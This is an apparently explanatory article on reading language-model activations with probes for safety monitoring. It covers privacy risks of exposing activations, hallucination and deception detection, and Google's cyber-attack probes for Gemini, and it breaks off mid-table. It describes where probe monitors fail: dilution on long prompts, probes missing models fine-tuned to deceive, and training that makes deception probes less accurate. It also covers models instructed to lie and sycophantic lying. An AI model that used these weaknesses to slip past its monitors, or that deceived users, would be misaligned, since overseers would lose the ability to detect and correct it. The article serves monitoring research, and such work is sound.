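# Reading a language model's activations for safety, and what exposing them reveals about users

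## What activations are, how a probe reads them, and who gets to see them

Activations are the intermediate numbers a language model computes while it processes text. Research papers also call them hidden states or internal states. They stay in the memory of the machine running the model, usually for no longer than the conversation lasts, and users never see them.

Safety researchers study activations because probes, which are small detectors trained on these numbers, can pick up false statements, harmful requests and planted misbehaviour, often with far less computation than a second model reading the same conversation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind the probes that Google now runs on Gemini, its main language model. Outside auditors would also like to see activations. But activations are computed from what the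 user typed, and *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) showed that someone who obtains them can often reconstruct the text. How much the use of activations for safety conflicts with user privacy depends on how many numbers there are, what a probe does with them, and who holds them.

### From a prompt to an array of numbers

The tutorial *Transformer Teardown* (2024) traces the prompt "What is the capital of Massachusetts? Answer in one word." through Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with the same dimensions as Llama-3-8B.

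A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 128,000 entries. The question is 12 tokens long, including punctuation. The chat format adds ten more, for a total of 22. These ten are markers for the start of the text and the edges of each turn, the names of the two speakers, and line breaks.

Each token has a row in a table that the model learned during training. The row, called the token's embedding, is a vector of 4,096 numbers. At this stage the vector doesn't depend on context, so "capital" gets the same one in a question about Massachusetts as in a question about bank lending. Stacking the embeddings of the prompt's 22 tokens gives a 22 by 4,096 array.

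The array then passes through 32 layers, and its shape never changes. Each layer does two things. An attention step moves information between tokens, and a small neural network, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), then transforms each token's vector separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the computation at layer ℓ as follows, leaving out some rescaling:

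h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

The attention and MLP steps each add their output to a token's vector, so after any layer the vector equals the token's original embedding plus everything those steps have added so far. Neither step overwrites the embedding, although later additions can cancel or outweigh it.

In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The vector for "capital" therefore depends only on the text up to and including "capital", while the vector at the final position can draw on the whole prompt. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to choose the next token, which here should be "Boston". It then appends that token to the input and repeats the process.

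So the model produces one vector per token per layer. For this 57-character question, that means 32 layers × 22 tokens × 4,096 numbers per vector, or about 2.9 million numbers. At two bytes per number, the vectors from a single layer take up about 180 kilobytes. Larger models produce more. According to Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the 405-billion-parameter version has 126 layers of width 16,384, or about two million numbers per token.

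Models also keep a second set of numbers, called the KV cache. In each layer, the attention step computes a "key" and a "value" from every token's vector. Every new token needs the keys and values of all the tokens before it, so the software stores them instead of recomputing them. In Llama-3-8B, each key and each value has 1,024 entries, so the cache holds 65,536 numbers per token across the 32 layers. At two bytes per number, a conversation of 8,192 tokens takes up a gigabyte. Meta designed the model so that groups of attention heads, the parallel units within an attention step, share their keys and values, which makes the cache a quarter of the size it would otherwise be.

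Each key and value is a rescaled activation vector multiplied by a fixed matrix, and the key is also rotated to encode its position. Keys and values are therefore not activations in the sense used so far, but whoever holds the cache holds a condensed copy of the activations, with about half as many numbers.

### A linear probe

The simplest useful detector is a linear probe. It takes one activation vector h and computes

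p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

The list w contains 4,096 weights, one for each entry of h, and b is a single number. The product w·h is the sum of the two lists multiplied entry by entry. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps the total to a value between 0 and 1, so p can serve as an estimated probability that, for example, the request is harmful. The probe has 4,097 numbers, compared with eight billion in the model. The idea goes back to Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, who trained linear classifiers on successive layers of a network to measure what could be decoded at each, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) recounts.

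Training needs labelled examples. Researchers collect prompts, mark each one 1 (harmful) or 0 (harmless), run them all through the model and save the vectors from one layer. An optimiser then adjusts w and b to make the following penalty, averaged over the examples, as small as possible:

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where y is the label. A confident wrong answer costs a great deal and a hesitant one costs little. The model itself stays frozen throughout. There is also a cruder recipe that needs no optimiser: average the vectors of the positive examples, subtract the average of the negative ones, and use the difference as w.

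Most of the work in building a probe goes into preparing the training examples. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) wanted to detect conversations in which a model's answer could have serious real-world consequences, such as medical or investment advice. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write the training prompts and rate the stakes of each from 1 to 10, then discarded those with middling scores. Their early datasets relied too heavily on particular words, so a probe trained on them might learn only to spot words like "trivial" or "minor". To reduce this risk, they also removed prompts that a simple word-counting classifier found too easy. They chose which layer to read by trial, settling on layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B.

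A prompt produces many vectors but usually needs only one verdict, so the probe's designer must also choose how to combine them. McKenzie and colleagues compared six methods. Using only the last token's score consistently did badly. Plain averaging and two schemes that give some tokens more weight than others all did well, with similar results. Google's engineers found that very long inputs need their own designs.

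At run time the probe adds almost no computation, because the model has already computed the activations. The probe needs about 4,096 multiplications per token, while the model uses some eight billion weights on the same token. The usual alternative is to have another language model read every conversation. Kramár and colleagues point out that this could double the cost if the monitor is as capable as the model it monitors. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that probes use about a million times less computation than medium-sized language models used as monitors, with comparable accuracy.

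### What a working probe shows

If a linear probe does well on examples it wasn't trained on, the activations contain the information and a weighted sum is enough to extract it. But the model may not use it. Barez and colleagues give several reasons for caution. A vector may contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. The probe may have learned something that merely correlates with the property in the training data, as word frequency correlates with part of speech. And a sufficiently flexible probe can score well by fitting noise. One way to check for this is to train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels. If it does nearly as well, its success on the real labels means little.

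A linear probe's failure to find information is also ambiguous, because the information may be present in a form the probe can't decode. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* distinguishes whether information is present from whether a linear probe can decode it, and cites work in which a non-linear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear ones.

To test whether a model relies on what a probe has found, researchers have to intervene. One method, amnesic probing, removes the probe's direction from the vector,

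h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

and then lets the model carry on with the altered vector. If its behaviour changes, the removed information probably mattered. If nothing changes, the matter stays open, since the model may hold the same information in some other form.

This hardly matters for a safety filter, as Barez and colleagues accept, because a filter only has to detect the bad request, which it can do without any account of the mechanism. It matters more to an auditor who wants to conclude that a model "knows" it is lying. A patient's name left in a vector is a privacy risk even if the model never uses it, because anyone who can decode the vector can read the name.

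### How to score a detector

A probe outputs a number between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it raises a flag. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the probe flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

Papers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), a single figure that doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. But the AUROC covers every threshold, including many that nobody would use in practice. The best probe of McKenzie and colleagues had an average AUROC above 0.95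 on their development data. On the test data, with the threshold set to flag only 1% of harmless cases, it caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, while the best language-model monitor caught 55%.

Rarity makes things harder still. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is harmful and that a detector has 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%, which would be very good. Out of a million requests:

- 100 are harmful, and the detector flags 90 of them.
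- 999,900 are harmless, and the detector flags about 1,000 of them.

Of the 1,090 flags, 90 are correct, or about 8%. Catching all 100 harmful requests would raise that to only 9%. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or about one false flag in 11,000 harmless requests.

The same effect makes test results look better than they are. McKenzie and colleagues used test sets with equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes cases. If a probe has 43% recall and a 1% false positive rate, about 98% of its flags on such a set are correct. If the same probe had to find something that occurs once in 10,000 requests, about one flag in 230 would be correct. High-stakes conversations are surely much more common than that, but cyber-attacks and attempts to build weapons may not be. Kramár and colleagues accounted for this when choosing their threshold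 by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

Such a detector can still be useful. If a flag only sends the request to a slower and better classifier, that classifier has to handle about one request in 900, which takes little compute. But if a flag blocks the user or shows the conversation to a person, this happens to eleven harmless users for every harmful one.

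### Who holds the activations, and whose text is behind them

A probe needs access to the model's activations, so either the provider runs it or someone else receives the activation vectors. Whether that puts anyone's privacy at risk depends first on whose text the model processed.

The provider, the company that operates the model, normally has the user's text already. Activations are a fixed function of that text and the model's weights, so a provider that holds both could recompute them at any time and learns nothing from them that it could not have worked out from the text. This changes if the provider deletes conversations but keeps the activations, which would then be a second copy of data it had promised to erase. Collections of training examples are worth checking for the same reason. Some of the harmless examples in Google's study came from real user traffic, with personal details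 removed.

Outside auditors have different levels of access to a model, and papers don't agree on what to call them. Black-box access lets an auditor only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access, in the broad sense, also lets the auditor inspect or compute with the model's activations, gradients (which measure how the output would shift if an internal number changed slightly) or weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reserves "white-box" for full access, including the ability to retrain the model, and calls a limited view of activations "grey-box". Dong and colleagues, who study attacks, use "black-box" for an auditor who sees activations but not weights, even though the same auditor has white-box access in the broad sense.

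An auditor's own test prompts contain no users' secrets unless they draw on real conversations or medical notes, as some common test sets do. An auditor who writes 5,000 trick questions and receives the activations for them learns about the model, and could at worst reconstruct the questions. Live traffic, however, can contain users' secrets. Dong and colleagues imagine an auditor who has permission to examine the activations of users' queries and does the job as agreed, but quietly stores the vectors and works on them later.

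In collaborative inference, several parties each run some of a model's layers and pass the activations to the next party. Dong and colleagues cite systems that spread a model over devices close to the user, over graphics processors in different parts of the world, or over several servers that together run models of up to 405 billion parameters. In one common arrangement, the user's own device runs the early layers and sends only activations to the cloud, to protect privacy by keeping the text on the device. All the activations come from live use, and the party receiving them gets activations for the reply as well as the question, because each token of the reply is fed back through the layers. That party may also know the model's weights. At least one of these systems requires this so that servers can choose which layers to run.

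The cloud host is easier to overlook. When a company runs a model on rented machines, the KV cache sits in memory that the host owns. Unless the hardware prevents it, an operator of those machines could copy the cache, which covers every layer and every token of the conversation so far.

| Who | What they can see | Whose text is behind it | What it could add to what they hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | All activations | Its users' | Nothing, as long as it keeps the text |
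| Auditor using test prompts | Whatever the provider grants | The auditor's own | Facts about the model, none about users |
| Auditor examining live traffic | Whatever the provider grants | Users' | Users' prompts and the replies |
| Partner in collaborative inference | Every token's vector at the layer where its share begins | Users' | Users' prompts and the replies |
| Cloud host | The KV cache, for all layers | Users' | Users' prompts and the replies |

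Providers can share very different amounts of activation data. A provider can share every token's vector, which for the Massachusetts question means 22 × 4,096 numbers per layer. It could instead share one vector for the whole prompt, either an average or the vector at the last token. Or it could run the probe itself and share only the score.

Identifying one token in the vocabulary takes about 17 bits. A vector of 4,096 two-byte numbers can hold 65,536 bits, enough in principle to encode more than 3,800 tokens. Its size therefore doesn't rule out that it contains the prompt, though an averaged vector may have lost the order of the words and much else. A score stored in two bytes has only 16 bits, slightly too few to identify even one token.

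That makes the score by far the safest thing to share, but it can still be sensitive. For example, if the probe detects signs of a mental health crisis, its output about a named person is health information. Enough scores from the same vector can also reveal the vector. Anyone who knows w and b can undo the sigmoid and recover w·h, which gives one linear equation in the 4,096 unknown entries of h. An auditor who is allowed to run any probe on the same vector and gets exact scores back needs 4,096 probes with linearly independent weight vectors to solve for h.

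## Detecting false statements and hallucinations from activations

Language models sometimes write false or unsupported statements, called hallucinations, in the same fluent, confident tone as true ones. If a model's activations differ between true and false sentences, a probe could flag the false ones without needing external sources.

### The first experiments

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, tested whether false statements can be detected from activations, using 6,084 short sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and science. They built most of the sentences from tables, taking the value from the right row for a true sentence ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1") and from another row for a false one ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). ChatGPT wrote the science sentences and their opposites, and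 two people checked them.

The researchers fed each sentence to a model, saved the activation vector of the last word at one layer, and trained a small neural network to predict from these vectors whether the sentence was true. They always trained the network on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it couldn't succeed by memorising facts about a topic such as cities. About half the sentences were true. Accuracy averaged 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA2-7b, two open models from Meta, each at its best layer. The same network trained on the output of BERT, an older and much smaller language model, reached only 54%, so the wording of the sentences revealed little about whether they were true. Asking OPT directly, with a few labelled examples in the prompt, also gave 54%.

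The paper's title refers to lying, but the main experiment did not test for it. To lie is to say something one believes to be false, in order to mislead. In the experiment, the model only read sentences that the researchers had prepared, and the labels recorded whether those sentences were true, regardless of what the model may have "believed". Accuracy fell to between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer, when Azaria and Mitchell tested 245 sentences that OPT had written itself. It reached 71% after they used some of those sentences to choose a better threshold. GPT-4 got 84% when simply asked which of the sentences were true. Azaria and Mitchell also explain why models write falsehoods without appealing to intent. A model commits to one word at a time, and after "Pluto is the smallest" there are few true ways to finish the sentence.

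Labels have a further drawback, which is that people can only label what they already know. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without them, using a method called contrast-consistent search. Each yes-no question goes into the model twice, once followed by "Yes" (x⁺) and once by "No" (x⁻). A probe p then learns from the two activation vectors by minimising

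[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to one, and the second keeps the probe from settling on 0.5 for both. The method answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that nothing in this formula is specific to truth. For any yes-no property h of the question, such as whether it contains the letter q, a probe that outputs h for the "Yes" version and 1 − h for the "No" version brings both terms to zero. In practice, the method finds whichever property stands out most. When Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of movie reviews, many of the probes sorted the reviews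 perfectly by the added word, and accuracy at distinguishing positive from negative reviews fell to chance.

### Near-perfect scores and what might explain them

Studies from 2026 mostly use labels, and some report much higher scores. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, tested three open models on four datasets of 400 items each, making 12 pairs of model and dataset. The models have seven to eight billion parameters and were quantized to four bits per weight so that they fit on a consumer graphics card. TruthfulQA asks questions that invite common misconceptions. HaluEval-QA supplies a passage with each question. FEVER contains claims to check against Wikipedia, and Aiersilan generated the fourth dataset from simple facts such as capitals and chemical symbols.

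The study compares probes with sampling-based detectors, which run the model several times on the same question and treat disagreement among the answers as a sign of guessing. It also tests attention entropy, a measure of how evenly the last token spreads its attention over the earlier ones. The table gives each method's AUROC range across the three models.

| Dataset | Probes | Sampling | Attention entropy |
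|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.904–0.925 | 0.433–0.541 | 0.489–0.603 |
| HaluEval-QA | 0.997–0.998 | 0.439–0.529 | 0.866–0.941 |
| FEVER | 0.921–0.960 | 0.425–0.527 | 0.580–0.686 |
| Simple facts | 0.998–1.000 | 0.489–0.528 | 0.639–0.774 |

The sampling column is almost useless for judging how well sampling detects false answers. The dataset supplies one true and one false answer to each question. The probe reads the supplied answer, but the sampling detectors get only the question, so their scores can't depend on whether the answer is true, and their AUROC has to be near 0.5. Aiersilan acknowledges this and expects sampling to do better when the model writes its own answers.

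The probes' scores also warrant some suspicion, especially on HaluEval-QA, where attention entropy in the first layer already scores 0.866 to 0.941, before the model has done much processing. Aiersilan attributes this to attention concentrating on the relevant words when the passage supports the answer. But a GPT-style model wrote the false answers, and they may differ from the true ones in length or phrasing, which would also change how attention spreads. The study doesn't include a classifier trained on the text alone, like Azaria and Mitchell's BERT control, to show how well style alone separates true answers from false ones.

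The perfect scores on simple facts may simply reflect sentences that appear in both the training and the test data. Aiersilan makes one true and one false sentence from each of 78 facts, which yields 156 sentences, but the dataset has 400, so it presumably repeats some. The test sets are also small, at 80 items, and the reported score is from the best of about 30 layers. TruthfulQA is the most informative of the four datasets because its wrong answers imitate plausible human mistakes, and the probes do worst on it.

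### Before, during and after the answer

A detector that reads a finished answer can only flag it or withdraw it. An earlier warning would let the system look something up or decline to answer. Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* that this is possible in principle, because the model computes its activations for each position before it picks the next token. They don't claim to have solved early detection.

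What a probe can detect depends on whether it reads the activations before or after the model answers. Before the first token of the answer, the model has processed only the question, so the probe can at best estimate how likely the model is to get it wrong. If the model would answer correctly half the time, the probe has to give the same score to correct and incorrect answers. After the answer, the probe can assess that specific answer.

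Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, compared the two on answers that models had generated. They tested Qwen3 models with 0.6, 8 and 32 billion parameters on trivia, school mathematics and medical exam questions. A linear probe reading the finished answer scored between 0.514 and 0.821, well below the figures for supplied answers. They then added a few trainable vectors to the model's input and trained these together with the probe, which raised the largest model's score on trivia from 0.755 to 0.868. In eight of nine cases, the improved probe given only the question beat the plain linear probe given the answer as well. A good part of what these detectors pick up is therefore probably the difficulty of the question. The drawback of the improved probe is that the extra vectors change the activations, so the text needs a separate run through the model.

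A probe can also score each token as the model writes it. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, looked for invented names, dates and citations in long answers, using labels from another model that checked each item with web search. A linear probe reached 0.902 and a small neural network 0.953, while two measures of the model's uncertainty about its next word stayed close to 0.5. At a false positive rate of 10%, which would flag many correct names and dates in a long answer, the linear probe caught 69% of the hallucinations and the neural network 70%.

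A signal from the middle of an answer can also reflect something other than correctness. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that pass each token through the same layers several times. It compares pairs of answers to the same question, one right and one wrong, at a point where neither has stated its conclusion. A probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, against 52% for the model's output probabilities combined with features of the question. But in a second set of 237 pairs, the right answer reached its conclusion later than the wrong one 78% of the time, so the probe may be detecting how close the model is to finishing.

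### Do activations hold more than the output?

These results have encouraged the idea that a model's activations often contain the right answer while it writes a wrong one. If so, someone with access to the activations could catch errors that nobody could find from the text and its probabilities. Testing this means checking whether a probe predicts mistakes better than a score computed from the output when both are applied to the same answers.

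Probes that read a model's activations mostly detect errors no better than simpler methods, or only slightly better. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) compares a probe with a measure based on the model's own token probabilities for predicting whether generated code is correct. The probe scored 0.842 against 0.838 for DiffuCoder, and 0.677 against 0.703 for Qwen2.5-Coder. In the study of looped models, adding activations to a set of simpler features raised the AUROC across questions by 0.053, with a 95% interval from slightly below zero to 0.109.

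*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) examines whether a detector's stated confidence matches how often the model is right. Before recalibration, probes matched or beat the output-based signals. After a standard correction that refits each score to observed frequencies, the output-based signals generally had lower calibration error, though a linear probe still had the smallest mean squared error.

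*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gains. The researchers built a probe with the cruder method, taking the difference between two averages, and used only fifty labelled questions. They then used the resulting direction to choose the best of several supplied answers. On ARC-Challenge, a four-option school science test, this raised accuracy from 48% to 80% for Qwen-2.5-7B and from 46% to 59% for Llama-3.1-8B. On TruthfulQA, Llama's accuracy rose from 29% to 80%.

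The baseline scores are low for these models because of how Armstrong and colleagues measured the output. They scored each option separately, using the probability the model assigns to its text, averaged over its tokens. The usual method is to show the model all four options and ask it to choose, and models of this size do much better that way. A gain over the lower score therefore doesn't establish that the activations contain an answer the model can't give. TruthfulQA is a special case, because its wrong answers are popular misconceptions and popular phrases get high probabilities.

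Armstrong and colleagues also tried the method on answers the model wrote itself. The model produced five candidate answers to each trivia question, and they used the direction to choose one. This gave 35.3% accuracy, compared with 36.0% for taking the model's most likely answer. Choosing a correct candidate whenever there was one would have given 46.7%. They attribute the method's poor result to the mismatch between short supplied answers and longer generated ones, and suggest training on the same format, which they leave for later work.

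*Masked by Consensus*, by Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, examines whether a model's own activations predict its mistakes better than another model's do. The researchers trained classifiers on how different models represent the same questions. On standard tests, a model's own activations gave no advantage. The researchers suspect this is because models tend to get the same questions right, in which case the classifiers are again mostly measuring how difficult the questions are.

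### Transfer from one kind of task to another

A provider can't train a probe on every kind of request, so a probe needs to work on data unlike its training examples. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier also worked on new topics, but its training and test sentences mostly had the same simple form.

Armstrong and colleagues found that their directions transferred between tasks of the same type but not to other types. The direction trained on school science questions improved answers on high-school biology by about 20 percentage points for two of three small models. On HellaSwag, where models choose a sensible continuation of a text, it made all three worse, by 11 to 27 points. On TruthfulQA it added 5 to 13 points, while a direction trained on TruthfulQA added 38 to 45.

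The cosines between the directions for science questions, biology and TruthfulQA fit this pattern. A cosine of 1 means two directions are identical, and 0 means they are at right angles. Across five models, the cosines were mostly below 0.17 and never above about 0.31. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, had already found that error detectors generalise only to tasks that need similar skills. When Mrykhin and Malykh trained a linear probe on two of their three datasets and tested it on the third, it scored between 0.51 and 0.57.

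Models may still have a general representation of truth. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes on Llama-3.3-70B transferred well among five types of plain true and false statements. They failed on some types of lying, but a probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. So there is a direction that works across these domains, but training on one narrow dataset doesn't reliably find it. A probe's high score on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on different traffic.

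### Reading a second model's activations

Most of the probes described so far read the activations of the model that wrote the answer, or would write it, so they can't be used on models whose owners keep activations private. The detector in *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) doesn't need that model's activations. It is for systems that retrieve documents and answer from them, where the usual failure is a statement that the documents don't support.

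A second model, the observer, reads the retrieved passages, the question and the finished answer without generating any text. The probe averages the observer's activations at a middle layer over the tokens in the answer. It leaves out the tokens in the passages and the question because these can be the same for a faithful answer and an unfaithful one. It then reduces the average to 512 numbers, to limit how much the probe can memorise, and applies a linear classifier.

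Rathmayr and colleagues trained the probe on 15,090 answers from RAGTruth, a dataset in which people had marked the unsupported passages. On 2,700 test answers from six different models, it reached an AUROC of 0.879 to 0.894, depending on the observer. The smallest observer, with three billion parameters, did nearly as well as one with 14 billion. When they left one model's answers out of the training data, the AUROC on that model's answers dropped by only about 0.02.

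They also asked each observer directly whether any part of the answer lacked support. The replies were much less accurate than a probe on the observer's activations, with an AUROC between 0.418 and 0.728. Much of this gap seems to come from training, so it is not strong evidence that activations hold more information than the output. The probe had learned from thousands of labelled examples, while the direct question used none, and LettuceDetect, a much smaller text classifier trained on the same dataset, scored 0.864. Averaging the scores of LettuceDetect and the probe gave an AUROC of 0.924, so the two catch partly different errors.

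The probe is less convincing where hallucinations are rare. About 35% of the test answers contained unsupported text, but for two of the six models the rate was near 10%. At the default threshold, the probe's F1 score for those two fell to about 0.40, from 0.76 overall for the best observer. (F1 combines recall with the share of flags that are correct.)

Mrykhin and Malykh saw something similar with trivia. Each model was generally better at spotting errors in its own answers than in other models' answers, but the best detector for any given model's answers was usually the largest model they tried. So the observer's size seems to matter more for spotting errors than access to the model that wrote the answer. A company that uses a closed model could run its own observer without the provider releasing any activations. Whoever runs the observer needs the documents, the question and the answer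 as plain text, so the method gives a user no privacy from that party.

### Falsehood, uncertainty and deception

A grounding probe tests whether an answer lacks support in a source document, but a supported answer can still be false if the document is wrong. Other probes have equally specific targets, but papers often use "truth", "hallucination" and "lying" loosely for all of them. At least three properties need to be distinguished: whether a statement is false, whether the model is uncertain about it, and whether the model is trying to mislead.

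| Case | False? | Uncertain? | Deceptive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model repeats a misconception it learned in training | Yes | No | No |
| The model guesses and happens to be right | No | Yes | No |
| The model guesses and is wrong | Yes | Yes | No |
| The model denies something it would normally answer correctly, to mislead the user | Yes | No | Yes |
| The model misleads with a carefully chosen true statement | No | No | Yes |

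Uncertainty is a useful warning sign for falsehood, but it misses confident mistakes. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) studies models trained to predict their own accuracy. On one set of medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated at 0.88 with how consistently it gave the same answer, but at only 0.76 with how often it was right. A model that makes the same mistake every time will look confident by this measure.

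Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, found that standard detectors fail on hallucinations that draw on things the model has learned about the subject. The activations for these hallucinations largely overlap with those for correct answers. Hallucinations that don't draw on such knowledge form separate clusters and are easy to detect. The researchers conclude that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge, rather than whether its answer is true.

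Researchers studying deception first have to rule out ignorance. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023) starts from Azaria and Mitchell's sentences and keeps only those that a smaller model, LLaMA-2-7b-chat, classified correctly with more than 85% probability. The researchers then told LLaMA-2-70b-chat either to answer honestly or to lie. They counted the model as dishonest only if its accuracy fell significantly below chance, since a model that didn't know the answers would be right about half the time. They had to word the prompt carefully to get the model to lie at all.

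A model that lies on request may have different activations from one that deceives unprompted. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes an experiment that applied probes trained on instructed lies to models fine-tuned to deceive without instruction. The probes separated honest from deceptive answers in one model but failed in another, whose reasoning and final answer diverged. The paper also cites work showing that rewarding a model for deception during training can make such probes less accurate.

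Sycophantic lying, in which a model says something false to agree with the user, is even harder to detect with a probe trained on plain facts. In the experiments on Llama-3.3-70B, probes that did well on ordinary true and false statements failed to detect it. Chat training appears to contribute to this failure. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* finds that probes transfer considerably better between plain facts and sycophantic lies in base models, which have not had this training, than in chat models.

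## Google's probes for cyber-attack requests to Gemini

A probe for cyber-attack requests has a better-defined target than a probe for lies, because it classifies the user's request, which doesn't depend on what the model believes. Kramár and colleagues built such probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google has since moved on to newer models, including the one covered in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), so the error rates below describe the method better than the current product. The job was hard because attack requests look like ordinary security work and Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens.

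### Attack requests and ordinary security work

Defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions. In the study, "How do I execute a SQL injection attack" (slipping commands into a database through an input field) counts as an attack. Requests to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach exploited a flaw in the Apache Struts software, or to check one's own code for vulnerabilities, count as harmless. Security specialists labelled these examples. The researchers also generated conversations that start innocently and become malicious over several turns, along with matching ones that stay harmless. Ordinary programming requests somewhat resemble both kinds and are far more common than either.

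The training set had only 3,175 examples, none of them long. The researchers made the test data different because a deployed probe will run on text unlike its training examples. The harmless training prompts came from one Google product and the harmless test prompts from another. The researchers chose thresholds using harmless prompts unrelated to programming, then tested on programming prompts only. They also tested on material with no counterpart in training: known jailbreaks, attacks that Gemini had rewritten, and prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. To make the long prompts, they surrounded a short request with code from public repositories, placing the request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

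Testing a standard attention probe only on data from the same source as its training data would have hidden the main problem, which was how often it missed long attacks. On 12 public datasets tested this way, the probe was among the best designs, with a median AUROC of 0.98, but the same design missed 88% of the long attacks on Gemini.

### Why probes trained on short prompts fail on long ones

The simplest probe scores every token and takes the mean. For a prompt of n tokens with activation vectors x₁ to xₙ, and leaving out the constant b,

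f_mean = (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ

Suppose the 20 tokens of a harmful request score +10 each, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags any prompt whose mean score is above zero. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the mean is (200 − 180)/200 = 0.1, so the probe flags it. In a prompt of 20,000 tokens, the mean is (200 − 19,980)/20,000, or about −0.99, so the probe misses the same request. The highest token score is +10 in both prompts.

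An attention probe tries to fix this by giving relevant tokens more weight. A small neural network first turns each xⱼ into a shorter vector yⱼ. Each of the probe's heads h then has two learned vectors, q for how much a token should count and v for how harmful it looks:

f_attn = Σₕ [ Σⱼ exp(qₕ·yⱼ)(vₕ·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(qₕ·yⱼ) ]

This helps with irrelevant text, up to a point. If q·y is 5 higher for the harmful tokens than for the rest, each of them counts about 148 times as much. With one head, the 20,000-token prompt then scores +0.42, which is enough for a flag. But a million-token prompt scores −0.97, because a weighted average still dilutes the signal once there is enough other text. (At one point the paper describes the attention probe's problem on long prompts as too many false alarms. Its results show the opposite: no false alarms on long harmless prompts, and most of the attacks missed.)

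The MultiMax probe drops the average and takes each head's highest-scoring token:

f_MultiMax = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ)

Harmless text can no longer lower the score, but every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token had an independent one in ten million chance of triggering a false alarm, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens would set off the probe 0.01% of the time, and one of a million tokens would set it off 9.5% of the time.

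The researchers' preferred design is a compromise. It computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest window. For one head, with αⱼ for the attention weight and vⱼ for the token's score, the window ending at token t gives

v̄ₜ = Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ, summed from j = t − 9 to t

and the output is maxₜ v̄ₜ. A stray token now has to outweigh its neighbours. If one token scores +8 among others at −1, MultiMax returns 8, while a window with equal weights returns (8 − 9)/10 = −0.1. A run of 20 harmful tokens fills at least one window completely and still scores 10.

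An earlier remedy, proposed by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues in Anthropic's *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, takes a moving average of the token scores, in which each new token counts for half, and outputs the highest value the average reaches. On Gemini's long prompts, this method missed only 1.7% of attacks but flagged 13.6% of harmless prompts.

Training on long prompts also works, but the activations take up a lot of memory. A million-token prompt in a model the size of Llama-3-8B would produce about eight gigabytes of activations at a single layer, and Google's full set of long examples didn't fit in the memory of its accelerator chips. The researchers had to move data in and out of memory, which made training 22 times as expensive.

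Google also tried designing probes automatically with its AlphaEvolve system, which uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best. Starting from an attention probe, AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs and came up with taking maxima on its own. Its best design performed about as well as the rolling-window probe.

### How the probes compare with Gemini itself

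The researchers also had three Gemini models judge whether each prompt was a cyber-attack request. The table compares the models' results with those of the main probe designs, in percentages.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
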